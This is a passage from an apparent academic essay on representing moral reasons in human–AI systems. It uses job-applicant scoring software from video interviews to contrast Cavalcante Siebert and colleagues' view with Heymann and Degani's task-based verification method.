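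Moral reasons are even harder to include. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the representations to cover them, but write that judging whether an AI system stays within its moral limits is "not a binary check", because people disagree about those limits, which also change with context. Their other main example is software that scores job applicants from video interviews. The applicant, the employer and the software all need compatible representations of what makes someone competent. Heymann and Degani's method starts from a task that is "beyond dispute", but in this example the parties disagree about the task itself. The method could still check whether an applicant can tell that software is doing the scoring, or whether a recruiter's decision to overrule a score takes effect.
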